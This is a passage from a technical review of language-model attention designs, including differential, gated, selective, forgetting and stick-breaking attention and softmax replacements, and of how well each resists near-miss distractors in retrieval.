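Most of this dispute concerns facts learned in training. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling knowledge, and that some false answers look much like true ones internally. This objection doesn't apply to the pairs in *Legible Failures*, which the model can't have memorized.

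Detecting an error is also easier than finding the right answer. In *Legible Failures*, disagreement between the probe and the output detected errors only slightly better than the spread of the model's output probabilities did, and the difference could be due to chance. But the probe sometimes identifies the correct word, which the spread doesn't do. Comparing the probe's reading with the model's second choice would show how much of the probe's information about the correct word is already visible in the output.

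### Why steering failed in other studies

Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers to TriviaQA questions in seven models and failed in all of them. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make Qwen2.5-7B recognize medical emergencies it had missed in patient messages. Their best steering method corrected 24% of the missed cases but made the model miss 6% of the emergencies it had previously detected.

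| | *Legible Failures* | Roy and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Pairs in the prompt | Facts learned in training | Patient message and medical knowledge |
| Steering direction | From the model's word to the probe's word, for each prompt | One direction separating correct from wrong answers | One direction from missed to detected emergencies |
| Output | One word | Short answer | Free text, searched for urgent keywords |
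| Errors corrected | 10% to 67% | 0% | 24% |

The steering direction probably explains much of the failure on TriviaQA. A general direction toward correctness doesn't specify which answer to give, and the model may not have learned the fact. In *Legible Failures*, the steering direction points to a particular word already in the prompt. Roy and colleagues also steered at only one layer and position, and they note that a broader intervention might work.

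This explanation doesn't fit the medical task as well, because a single direction can distinguish an emergency from a routine message. Basu and colleagues report that a probe separated emergencies from routine cases with a score of 0.982 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, while the model detected only 45% of emergencies. The probe's score is weaker evidence than it appears that the model had recognized the emergencies it missed, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 emergency cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 routine cases were real messages. A probe that only recognized who had written the text would score about 0.83. The model also had to turn its assessment into free text containing the right keywords, so steering at one layer had less direct control over the result.

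No experiment has isolated these differences. One test would be to steer with a single general direction on the pairing task. If that failed where steering toward a particular word succeeds, the choice of direction would be the likely cause.

### From word pairs to passages

The pairing experiments are most relevant to prompts where several passages give the same kind of fact about similar things, such as the opening years of the bridge and the tunnel. They show that a model can sometimes retain the right link and still output the wrong item. Gong found the same with lures in the N-back task.

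Judging the relevance of a whole passage is harder because it may support an answer indirectly, answer only part of a question, or need to be combined with another passage. A probe for relevance could also succeed just by measuring how many words a passage shares with the question, and a near-miss passage may share more than the gold passage. Zhu and colleagues' focus directions raised accuracy without anyone marking the gold document, which suggests that some heads can pick out relevant text. But that method trains new vectors, so it doesn't show that the model had already identified the right document.

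The control from the pairing task could be adapted to passages by keeping the Harwick passages fixed and asking about the bridge in one prompt and the tunnel in another. The gold passage for one question is then the near miss for the other. A probe that tracks relevance should swap its labels for the two passages between prompts, while one that responds to their topic or style should not. Showing that the model represents relevance without using it would also require the probe to succeed on the prompts where the model gives the wrong year.

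## Training experiments: differential attention

Steering, masking and patching change a model after training. Researchers can instead build a different attention mechanism into the model before training starts. To test the new mechanism, they train one model with it and another with standard attention on the same data, then compare the two. The whole network adapts to the mechanism during training, which avoids the abnormal states that ablation creates. But the two models end up with different weights everywhere, so a better score doesn't show why the new mechanism helps.

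Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known design of this kind in *Differential Transformer*. They observed that standard transformers put a lot of attention weight on irrelevant context and called this weight attention noise. In slides for a 2025 conference, Ye and colleagues attributed it partly to softmax, which gives every token a positive weight.

### Two attention maps in each head

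A differential head has two sets of queries and keys and applies softmax to each. This gives two sets of attention weights, called maps, over the same tokens. The head subtracts part of the second map from the first:

wⱼ = aⱼ − λ·bⱼ

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the weights that the two maps give to token j, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. The head then combines the value vectors using the new weights and normalizes the result:

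output = (1 − λ_init) · RMSNorm(Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ)

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Ye and colleagues compare the subtraction to noise-cancelling headphones, which remove the sound common to two signals.

All heads in a layer share one λ, which the model learns during training:

λ = exp(p₁·r₁) − exp(p₂·r₂) + λ_init

The four vectors p₁, r₁, p₂ and r₂ are trainable. The constant λ_init is 0.8 − 0.6·exp(−0.3(l − 1)) in layer l, which is 0.2 in the first layer, 0.7 in the seventh and close to 0.8 in deep layers. Differential heads have value vectors twice as wide as usual, so the model has half as many heads and about the same number of parameters. Training was 6% to 12% slower than with standard attention.

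### When subtraction removes a near miss

Suppose a head attends to a gold passage, a near-miss passage and some filler, and λ is 0.7. The table shows invented attention weights for two cases with the same first attention map.

| | Gold | Near miss | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Second map, case A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Result, case A | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Second map, case B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
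| Result, case B | 0.33 | 0.28 | −0.31 |

In case A, the second map attends strongly to the near miss, and the subtraction cancels it completely. In case B, the second map attends mostly to filler, so the subtraction only lowers the near miss's weight from 88% to 85% of the gold passage's. The filler also ends up with a large negative weight, so the head writes the reverse of the filler's content.

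Subtraction removes only what both maps share, so the maps must differ on the gold passage to preserve it. If they were identical, every weight would shrink to 0.3 of its value and the normalization would undo the change. To remove a near miss, the second map must attend to it while mostly ignoring the gold passage, which requires queries and keys that can tell the two passages apart. Standard attention fails on near misses because it can't reliably make this distinction. Whether a second map does better depends on what the model learns, since the formula doesn't guarantee it.

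### The original results

Ye and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, one with differential and one with standard attention. In their main retrieval test, they inserted sentences that each assign a "magic number" to a city, then asked for the numbers of one or two cities. These are the accuracies in contexts of 4,000 tokens:

| Attention | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
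|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Differential | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With six sentences and two cities to look up, the differential model was 30 points more accurate than the standard model. After further training on longer texts, it also stayed accurate in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, while the standard model's accuracy declined.

They also measured attention during this test. When the answer was at the end of the context, the standard model put 0.09 of its normalized attention on the answer and 0.49 on irrelevant text. The differential model put 0.40 on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text. The paper doesn't explain how it normalizes weights that can be negative, so these numbers may be weaker evidence of noise cancelling than they look. If it adds positive and negative weights together, they can cancel out. In case B above, the near miss and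 the filler add up to −0.03, which would look like almost no noise even though the near miss has nearly as much weight as the evidence.

The differential model also did better on question answering and summarization, where GPT-4o judged whether each answer was accurate:

| Task | Dataset | Standard | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Qasper | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Question answering | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.46 |
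| Question answering | 2WikiMQA | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Summarization | XSum | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Summarization | CNN/DM | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Summarization | MultiNews | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Each figure is an average over 100 examples, so a 10-point gap on one dataset could be due to chance, but gains on all six datasets are unlikely to be.

### Were the distractors near misses?

The sentences about other cities have the same wording as the evidence and a number in the same place, but each names a different city, so the model can find the right sentence by matching a single word from the question. Capable models do this easily, as Gemma-3-4B did with the differently labelled codes in Ghaffari and colleagues' test. The standard model's 0.55 may therefore reflect weak retrieval in a small, lightly trained model more than a general limit of softmax attention.

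A harder test would use distractors that share part of the name, such as the Harwick Tunnel in a question about the Harwick Bridge. HotpotQA comes closer to this because its distractors are near misses. The gain there was 10 points, but the researchers did not compare results with and without the distractors, so the differential model may just be better at answering such questions. Recording the two maps separately on these prompts would show whether the second map covers the near misses, as in case A, or mostly the filler, as in case B.

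### Does the gain come from cancelling noise?

In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) argue that noise cancelling is only part of the explanation. The original weights were not public, so they trained their own 0.4-billion-parameter differential model on about 30 billion tokens.

Some of their measurements support the original account. The two attention maps in each head were similar overall but differed more on the 5% of tokens that received the most attention. Subtraction would therefore cancel much of the weight on unimportant tokens and keep more of the weight on important ones.

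However, the final weights were spread across many tokens, whereas a head that ignored everything irrelevant should concentrate them on a few. Outside the lowest layers, fewer weights were close to zero than in a standard model. Many tokens instead had negative weights, which grew relative to the positive ones in higher layers. In a task where the model had to identify which of two people received something, the differential model gave the other person's name a negative weight. Kong and colleagues conclude that negative weights let a head mark a token as irrelevant and use that information, while a standard head can only give the token less weight.

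A negative weight could reduce distraction more than cancelling does, because a head that gives 1958 a negative weight could lower the wrong year's logit. A standard transformer can also do this, but it needs a separate head whose output matrix reverses what it reads, like the heads in *Copying Before Suppression* that lower the logit of a repeated name. With negative weights, a single head can copy one token and suppress another.

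Kong and colleagues propose two further causes:

- *Less redundancy.* Heads in the differential model attended to more varied tokens and contributed more evenly to the output. A standard model with half as many, wider heads did not show this variety, so the number of heads doesn't explain it.
- *Easier training.* The differential model had lower loss and steadier gradients. Most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers fixed λ instead of letting the model learn it.

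The original paper contains some evidence for the second cause. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, differential attention lowered the loss from 3.087 to 3.062. Without the normalization in each head, the loss rose to 3.122, worse than with standard attention. The subtraction therefore helps only if training remains stable. The gain also extended beyond retrieving text from the context. The loss fell by 0.018 on tokens that completed a phrase seen earlier in the text and by 0.025 on all other tokens, although the first drop is larger as a percentage (2.0% against 0.8%).

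None of these findings isolates a cause. Kong and colleagues compared trained models but did not, for example, remove the negative weights from a differential model while leaving the rest intact. Their model's advantage was also small, averaging 42.9% on 11 general benchmarks compared with 42.4% for a standard model trained on the same data, and it scored 6.5 points lower than the standard model on one of them.

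### Adapting existing models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so Kong and colleagues also developed DEX, a method for adding a similar operation to an existing model. DEX keeps the head's single softmax map and changes its output o:

o′ = o − λ·f(o)

Here f is a trained projection. The researchers apply it to the half of the heads in each layer whose attention is most spread out. They raise λ gradually from zero while also training the key, value and output matrices on 887 million tokens.

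DEX raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.3% on a retrieval test with eight inserted sentences, one of which contained the answer. This comparison is with the original model, so the extra training may account for part of the gain. On the 11 general benchmarks, the researchers compared DEX with other ways of training on the same data. DEX averaged 64.2%, against 61.8% for LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. But the lead comes entirely from WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, where DEX gained 26 points over the original model. Across the other ten benchmarks, DEX averaged 64.3% and LoRA 64.4%.

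DEX has no second attention map and no negative attention weights, so its gains can't come from subtracting attention to irrelevant passages. If f is linear, as the description suggests, the model could produce the same outputs by changing the head's output matrix, which DEX trains anyway. Any advantage would then have to come from easier training.

### Averaging instead of subtracting

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, worry that subtraction removes too much. They use "attention noise" mainly to mean the weight on punctuation and special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text. In a small differential model, an average of 41% of heads gave the beginning token a negative weight. Earlier studies found that models perform worse without this attention sink.

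Their alternative treats noise as random error in the attention scores and averages it out before softmax:

weights = softmax((1/S) · Σₛ qₛ·kₛ / √d)

The head splits its queries and keys into S parts, usually eight, each of size d. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, this design averaged 48.9% on eight general benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for differential attention and 47.2% for standard attention.

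The Integral Transformer's averaging gives an ordinary attention score multiplied by a constant, because the dot products of the parts add up to the dot product of the whole vectors. With eight parts, the scores are about 2.8 times smaller than a standard head would compute from the same queries and keys. The model may therefore differ from a standard transformer mainly in starting training with more evenly spread attention, though encoding positions separately in each part could also matter. Its better results are weak evidence that averaging removes noise.

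The study is also an independent test of differential attention. Kobyzev and colleagues used the published code, applied differential attention in the upper half of the layers, and tested the models on long documents. Three of their question-answering datasets also appear in the original paper. The scores below measure word overlap with the right answer, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4o's judgments.

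| Dataset | Standard | Differential | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 9.2 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| HotpotQA | 5.9 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 14.3 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

Differential attention did worse than standard attention on all six question-answering datasets in this test, including the three where Ye and colleagues had found gains. It did better on code completion. The test was hard because the researchers extended the context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens without further training, and all three models scored poorly. The results suggest that differential attention's advantage depends on how the model was trained and tested, but they don't refute Ye and colleagues' findings.

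### Unequal groups and Mamba

*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), from the company Motif Technologies, questions whether the second map needs as many heads as the first. In this design, several signal heads share one noise head, whose map each of them subtracts. The company trained models with about 0.9 billion parameters and 48 heads:

| Signal heads : noise heads | Change in average score from 1:1 |
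|---|---|
| 2:1 | −0.28% |
| 3:1 | +0.88% |
| 5:1 | −0.08% |
| 11:1 | −2.01% |

The best ratio, 3:1, gained only about 0.3 points, and the ratios on either side lost slightly, so its advantage may be chance. The drop at 11:1 is larger and suggests that a model needs more than a few noise heads. These benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic without added distractors, so they don't show whether having fewer noise heads makes a model worse at cancelling near misses.

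Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025), in *Differential Mamba*, applied the idea to Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward through the text in a running state instead of using softmax attention. They subtracted the output of one Mamba block from that of another and normalized the result. In 12-layer models, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.4 to 20.0 on Wikipedia text. They also replaced the last 12 layers of a larger model with differential ones. After fine-tuning on BABILong's long-story tasks, this model scored up to 2.11 times as high as ordinary Mamba.

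The result is relevant to the debate about negative weights. A Mamba layer also combines earlier tokens using something like weights, but these can already be negative. If subtraction helps Mamba too, then allowing negative weights can't fully explain why subtraction helps.

Schneider and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's final output from each layer. The probability of the right answer was higher in most layers of the new model, which they interpret as less noise. The difference was largest in the early layers. Since only the last 12 layers contained the new mechanism, a difference near the input would have to come from fine-tuning rather than directly from the subtraction.

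### Sensitivity to small changes

Subtraction can also make attention less stable. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) considers how quickly the two maps respond to a small change in the input. If their gradients are g₁ and g₂, with an angle θ between them, the gradient of the difference has the squared length

|g₁ − λg₂|² = |g₁|² + λ²|g₂|² − 2λ|g₁||g₂| cos θ

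When the maps respond in opposite directions, cos θ is negative and the last term adds to the total. If λ is 0.7 and the gradients have equal length, exactly opposite responses make the difference 1.7 times as sensitive as the first map alone. The paper argues this is a by-product of the design, since the two maps have to cover the same text with opposing strengths.

In case A, suppose a slight rewording raises the near miss's weight from 0.35 to 0.40 in the first map and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45 in the second. Its final weight rises from 0 to 0.085, a larger change than the 0.05 shift in each map. A head that cancels one version of a near miss may therefore attend to a reworded version. This argument covers only attention weights, and other heads or later layers might offset the change before it affects the answer.

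### The second version and released models

Microsoft published a redesign in January 2026. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, make three main changes:

1. Each head computes its own λ for every token, and a sigmoid function keeps it between 0 and 1.
2. The model has twice as many query heads, and the two maps in each subtraction share their keys and values. The model then generates text about as fast as a standard one.
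3. The heads no longer normalize their outputs. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, its output shrinks to about a ninetieth of the normal size, and the old normalization enlarged it again by the same factor. In large training runs, this produced huge gradients.

With shared keys, a near miss has the same key in both maps, so only a different query can make the second map give it more weight than the evidence.

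Ye and colleagues tested the new version on large models, including one with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. After a trillion tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with standard attention, and training was more stable. They acknowledge that a standard transformer with twice as many heads could learn the same subtraction if pairs of heads had opposite output matrices, but they assume that models rarely learn this in training. A standard model with extra heads and the same number of parameters had a higher loss, which partly supports this assumption. These results don't show whether the new version reduces distraction. The experiments were still running, and the researchers planned to test long contexts before writing a formal report.

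Few released models use differential attention. Motif Technologies wrote in 2025 that large-scale adoption had been limited, with its own 2.6-billion-parameter model as an exception. The company then used the grouped version in Motif-2-12.7B, an open-weight model (*Motif 2 12.7B technical report*, 2025). This model shows that the design works at this size, but measuring the design's effect on distraction would require an otherwise identical model with standard attention.

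## Training experiments: gated, selective and stick-breaking attention

Besides differential attention, researchers have trained models with other changes to attention. Some shrink a head's output when the head has retrieved nothing useful, some lower the scores of older tokens, and some replace softmax with a function that puts more weight on the highest scores. A design can help a head favor 1931 over 1958 in the Harwick prompt only if it changes how the head's weight is divided between those two tokens. Several of the designs can't do that, and few of the experiments included near misses.

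### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate, a trained multiplier that can weaken a signal. The best one acts on each head's output:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(xW)

Here o is the head's weighted sum of value vectors, x is the normalized residual stream at the query position, and W is a trained matrix. The ⊙ multiplies each dimension of o by a separate number between 0 and 1. A simpler version uses a single number for the whole head.

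The main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised accuracy on the MMLU exam from 58.8% to 60.8%. The single-number version did almost as well, with a perplexity of 5.79 and an accuracy of 60.1%.

The gate acts after the head has mixed the passages. In the earlier example, a retrieval head put 20% of its weight on 1931 and 54% on 1958, adding 2.0 points to 1931 and 5.4 to 1958. A gate of 0.1 reduces these to 0.2 and 0.54. Other heads can then override this one more easily, but it still favours the wrong year by the same ratio. A gate with a separate value for each dimension could change the ratio only if the two years' vectors lay in different dimensions and the residual stream already indicated which to keep.

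Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate filters out context irrelevant to the current token, because its values are low (0.116 on average) and depend on that token. They did not test this by adding distractors to prompts, but measured perplexity and ran general benchmarks and RULER, a set of long-context tests that mostly involve finding hidden items. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER and the standard one 79.5. A large gap appeared only after the researchers stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, where the scores were 58.8 and 31.7. The stretching also lowered the standard model's score at 4,000 tokens by 6 points, compared with 2.4 for the gated one. The gate may therefore mainly help a model handle changes to its position encoding.

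Wang (2026) reports in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that production models now use this design. One is Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which combines gated attention with layers of another type. The model still lost accuracy to near misses in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so gating doesn't prevent the loss. We can't tell whether gating reduces it without comparing the model to an otherwise identical one that lacks gating.

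### How a gate removes the attention sink

A softmax head's weights must sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful puts them on an attention sink and writes almost nothing. A gate near zero has the same effect, so the model no longer needs the sink. Qiu and colleagues measured this in several variants:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
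| On the output, one number per dimension | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The gate apparently removes the sink only if it can close almost completely, differs between heads, and depends on the position doing the reading. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the explanation with a task in which a model must respond only at a trigger position. Softmax attention has to form a sink to solve this task, but attention that instead uses ReLU, which can return all zeros, solves it without one.

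Removing a sink does not reduce attention to distractors. The attention weights in a gated head still sum to 1, so as weight moved off the first token, the share on other tokens rose from 53% to 95%. Some of that weight may fall on irrelevant passages, and the gate then weakens the head's output. A heatmap of a gated model could be even more misleading than usual, since it shows the weights before the gate is applied.

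OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a related mechanism, the sink logit, which adds a trained constant to the softmax denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

The weights can now sum to less than 1. But b lowers every token's weight by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights of the gold passage and the near miss stays the same, as it does with an output gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* used collections full of near misses to test an additive sink that depends on context length, and found that it barely helped.

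*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence on gating covers only dense softmax models and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

### Gating each token's value

A gate can also act on each value vector before the head combines them. If gⱼ is the gate for token j, the head's output becomes Σⱼ aⱼgⱼvⱼ. This can change the ratio between two passages' contributions. With gates of 0.9 for 1931 and 0.3 for 1958, the head in the example would add 1.8 points to the right year and 1.6 to the wrong one.

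However, the gate depends only on the value vector. When the passages come before the question, their value vectors can't contain information about it, so 1958 would get the same gate if the question were about the tunnel. Such a gate can learn to weaken text that is rarely useful, but not a passage that is irrelevant only to the current question. An output gate can depend on the question, but it can't treat the passages separately.

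Wang separated the two kinds of benefit by training models of 10 to 350 million parameters on web text with a sink logit, a value gate or both. At 350 million parameters, the sink logit lowered the loss by 0.010 nats, and adding a value gate lowered it by a further 0.008 or 0.009, depending on the type of gate. Wang concludes that the two contribute equally at this size, though the 0.010 figure has a standard error of 0.008. The value gate's contribution is called "noise filtering", but noise here means unrelated features that share a value vector's dimensions, not text from the wrong passage. The loss figures don't measure distraction.

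Mamba, which uses gates to control how much each token changes its running state, provides more direct evidence. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) found that the gate values barely differed between the target's digits and the distractors' digits unless a flag marked the target entry as relevant. Copying the gate values from a flagged prompt into an unflagged one raised accuracy as much as the flag itself did. The gates could therefore suppress distractors, but without the flag they did not receive the information about which tokens to suppress.

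### Selective attention

In standard attention, a token can't affect how much later tokens read from earlier ones within the same layer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, changed this by subtracting a penalty from the attention scores:

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − Fᵢⱼ, where Fᵢⱼ = Σₖ max(0, Sₖⱼ)

The sum covers every token k after j and before i. Sₖⱼ is the score that one of the layer's existing heads gives token j with token k as the query, so the design adds no parameters. The first token is exempt from penalties so that it remains available as an attention sink.

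The main example is a list of assignments such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", where the answer is the latest value of x. When the model processes "x=3", it can add a penalty to "x=1", so only one strong match for x remains when it reaches the question.

Small transformers trained on lists of 128 assignments to three variables eventually reached 100% accuracy with either standard or selective attention. The selective model reached this in fewer than 1,000 training steps, when the standard model was at 26%. On new lists with only two possible values instead of 1,000, the selective model stayed at 100% and the standard model fell to 70%.

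The outdated entries in this test are close to near misses, because they have the right variable and format but the wrong value. However, the latest entry is always correct. Retrieved passages have no such order, and a later passage about the Harwick Tunnel might add a penalty to an earlier one about the bridge. Penalties can only grow, so nothing later in the prompt could reverse that.

The question's tokens come after both passages, so they could in principle fix the error by penalizing the near miss. In the earlier example, 1931 scores 5 and 1958 scores 6. A penalty of 3 on 1958 would give 1931 about 7.4 times as much weight as 1958. But the selecting head would have to score the near miss highly and the gold passage poorly, which requires telling them apart.

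Leviathan and colleagues evaluated their models on ordinary text using perplexity and short benchmark questions. Models trained on 512-token contexts matched standard models that had about twice as many attention heads. They also deleted heavily penalized tokens from memory. With 2,048-token contexts and an extra training term that rewards penalties, this cut the memory for attention 47-fold while matching a standard model's perplexity. However, a token that contributes little to predicting the next words may still hold the answer to a question asked much later.

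### The Forgetting Transformer

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, made older tokens fade at a rate that depends on the text. Each head computes a forget gate f between 0 and 1 at every token and changes the scores as follows:

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + log fⱼ₊₁ + log fⱼ₊₂ + … + log fᵢ

The logarithms are negative, so each intervening token lowers the score. If the gate is 0.99 at each of 100 tokens, the score falls by 1.0 point.

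The gates at tokens after both passages lower both scores equally. Only the gates between the passages change their relative weight, always in favour of the newer one. Forgetting can therefore reduce distraction from a near miss that comes before the gold passage, but it makes a near miss that comes after the gold passage more harmful. The effect is small in a head whose gates stay near 1. Lin and colleagues show one head that attends mostly to nearby text and another that attends across the whole context.

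The models had 760 million parameters and were trained on contexts of 16,384 tokens. The new models predicted text better than standard ones and found a hidden sentence with near-perfect accuracy in contexts up to the training length. These needle-in-a-haystack tests did not include similar but incorrect sentences.

The same models answered HotpotQA questions, which come with related passages that don't help answer them. Forgetting raised the score from 9.4 to 13.0 with a basic architecture but lowered it from 19.6 to 15.3 with an improved one. Lin and colleagues describe results on long-context tasks as on par with the standard transformer. Forgetting improved text prediction more when the training context was longer, but less when models were larger. They attribute the smaller advantage in larger models to those models handling long contexts better without forgetting.

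### Stick-breaking attention

Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, dropped softmax and its position encoding. A head instead works backwards from the newest token before the current position. Each token claims a share β of whatever weight is left:

aⱼ = βⱼ · Πₖ(1 − βₖ), where βⱼ = σ(sⱼ)

The product covers all tokens k between j and the position doing the reading. Suppose the gold passage has a claim of 0.9 and a near miss has a claim of 0.6, with nothing else in the context:

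| | Near miss is newer | Gold passage is newer | Softmax, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Near miss | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Unassigned | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the first case, the near miss takes 0.60 of the weight, and the gold passage gets nine tenths of the remaining 0.40, or 0.36. The near miss therefore receives more weight despite its lower score. At that nine-tenths share, an older gold passage gets more weight than the near miss only if the near miss takes less than 0.47. When the gold passage is newer, it takes nine tenths of the weight first, so all older distractors together get at most the remaining tenth.

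A head can leave most of its weight unassigned, so it doesn't need a sink when it reads almost nothing. Filler can still dilute attention. If a hundred newer tokens each take 1% of the remaining weight, only 37% is left for everything before them.

As with selective attention, the clearest test involves variables whose values change. Tan and colleagues gave two-layer networks a series of assignments and queries in which each query is followed by a new value for the same variable. Networks with softmax attention handled up to 128 variables and those with stick-breaking attention up to 192, the most tested. In one example, a softmax head attended to a variable's first value instead of the newer one. Their 1-billion-parameter stick-breaking model also tracked variables better than the softmax model on the RULER benchmark, even on inputs no longer than those it was trained on.

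They also trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on more than a trillion tokens. The larger stick-breaking model averaged 64.1% across eight general benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for a softmax model of the same size. Without further training, the 1-billion-parameter stick-breaking model found hidden items in contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, four times its training length. Stick-breaking attention made training 29% slower.

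Tan and colleagues expected stick-breaking attention to help on MMLU when the prompt contains worked examples, because the model would be less distracted by them. When the number of examples rose from zero to five, the advantage grew from 2.7 to 4.1 points in the smaller models but shrank from 4.7 to 3.8 in the 3-billion-parameter models. Stick-breaking helped in every case, but the results don't consistently support the distraction explanation.

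### Scaled and sparse replacements for softmax

The remaining designs sharpen attention without favouring newer text. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, countered the dilution of attention in long contexts by multiplying every score by s·log n before softmax, where n is the number of tokens and s is a constant learned for each head.

If near misses make up a share p of the context and score Δ points below the gold passage, they add p·n^(1 − sΔ) to the denominator of the gold passage's weight. This term vanishes as n grows only if Δ is greater than 1/s. Nakanishi uses s = 0.43 in one illustration, which means the gold passage must lead by more than 2.3 points. Gao and colleagues measured leads of 2 to 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, though a model trained with this function might produce different scores.

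Entmax, which Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested on long inputs, can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

aⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The head sets the threshold τ so that the weights sum to 1. The researchers set α to 1.5, so a token that scores 2 or more points below the top score always gets zero weight. Filler that scores this low has no effect, however much of it there is.

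The table applies the three functions to one gold passage and ten equally strong near misses. The Scalable-Softmax results use 10,000 tokens and s = 0.168, the value Nakanishi used to match ordinary softmax on average at the training length. All other tokens score too low to matter.

| Gold passage's lead | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| +0.1 points | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
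| −1 point | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both replacements shift attention further toward the passages a head already scores highest, so they help when the gold passage scores clearly higher than the near misses. When the scores are nearly equal, they make almost no difference, and when the near misses score higher, they remove more of the gold passage's weight.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on 1,024-token texts. Models using Scalable-Softmax could retrieve a city's "magic number" from contexts about ten times as long, where the standard model failed. Each context contained only one sentence giving a magic number, so this is again a plain needle-in-a-haystack test.

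Vasylenko and colleagues compared the functions directly and added a version of entmax that also adjusts the scores to the context length. The recall column gives results for small networks that had to find the value paired with a key. They were trained on sequences of 64 tokens and tested on sequences of about 65,000. The needle columns give results for models with 420 million parameters trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

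| Function | Recall | Simple needle, 16,000 tokens | Harder needle, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 26.7% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Entmax | 9.3% | 1.2% | 64.8% |
| Entmax with length adjustment | 95.3% | 97.4% | 83.2% |

Plain entmax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero, failed the simple needle test almost as badly as softmax, so exact zeros alone were not enough to pass it. The recall task has many pairs in the same format, but each key identifies one pair, as the labels do in Ghaffari and colleagues' secret-code test.

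The best evidence with near misses comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a question. Its largest web-search collection had 10,000 documents, made up of one correct document and 24 near misses for each of 400 questions. The unmodified model named the correct document first in 0.2% of cases. Combining two changes, scaling attention scores by log n and restricting some layers to selected documents, raised this to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model (20.2%).

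Some of the model's attention heads already ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so sharpening their attention could favor the right document. But only 24 of the 10,000 documents were chosen as near misses for each question, so the improvement may have come mostly from reducing the combined attention weight on the others. The model still got four in five answers wrong.

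### Comparing the designs

| Design | Weight on filler | Weight on near misses | Weight on sinks | Tested with near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gate | Not reduced; the gate weakens the whole head | Same | Greatly reduced | Not separately |
| Value gate | Not reduced, but the gate can weaken what the head reads from it | Can weaken their content, but not according to the question | Partly reduced | No |
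| Selective attention | Reduced if later tokens penalize it | Same | Not reduced; first token exempt | Only with outdated assignments |
| Forgetting Transformer | Reduced with age | Reduced relative to gold only if older | Reduced with age | HotpotQA, with mixed results |
| Stick-breaking | Reduced if its claims are low | Reduced if older than a strong gold passage | No sink needed | Only with outdated assignments |
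| Scalable-Softmax | Reduced | Reduced if gold leads | Not a target | Yes, combined with document selection |
| Entmax | Can be exactly zero | Reduced if gold leads clearly | Not a target | No; only with other keys in the same format |

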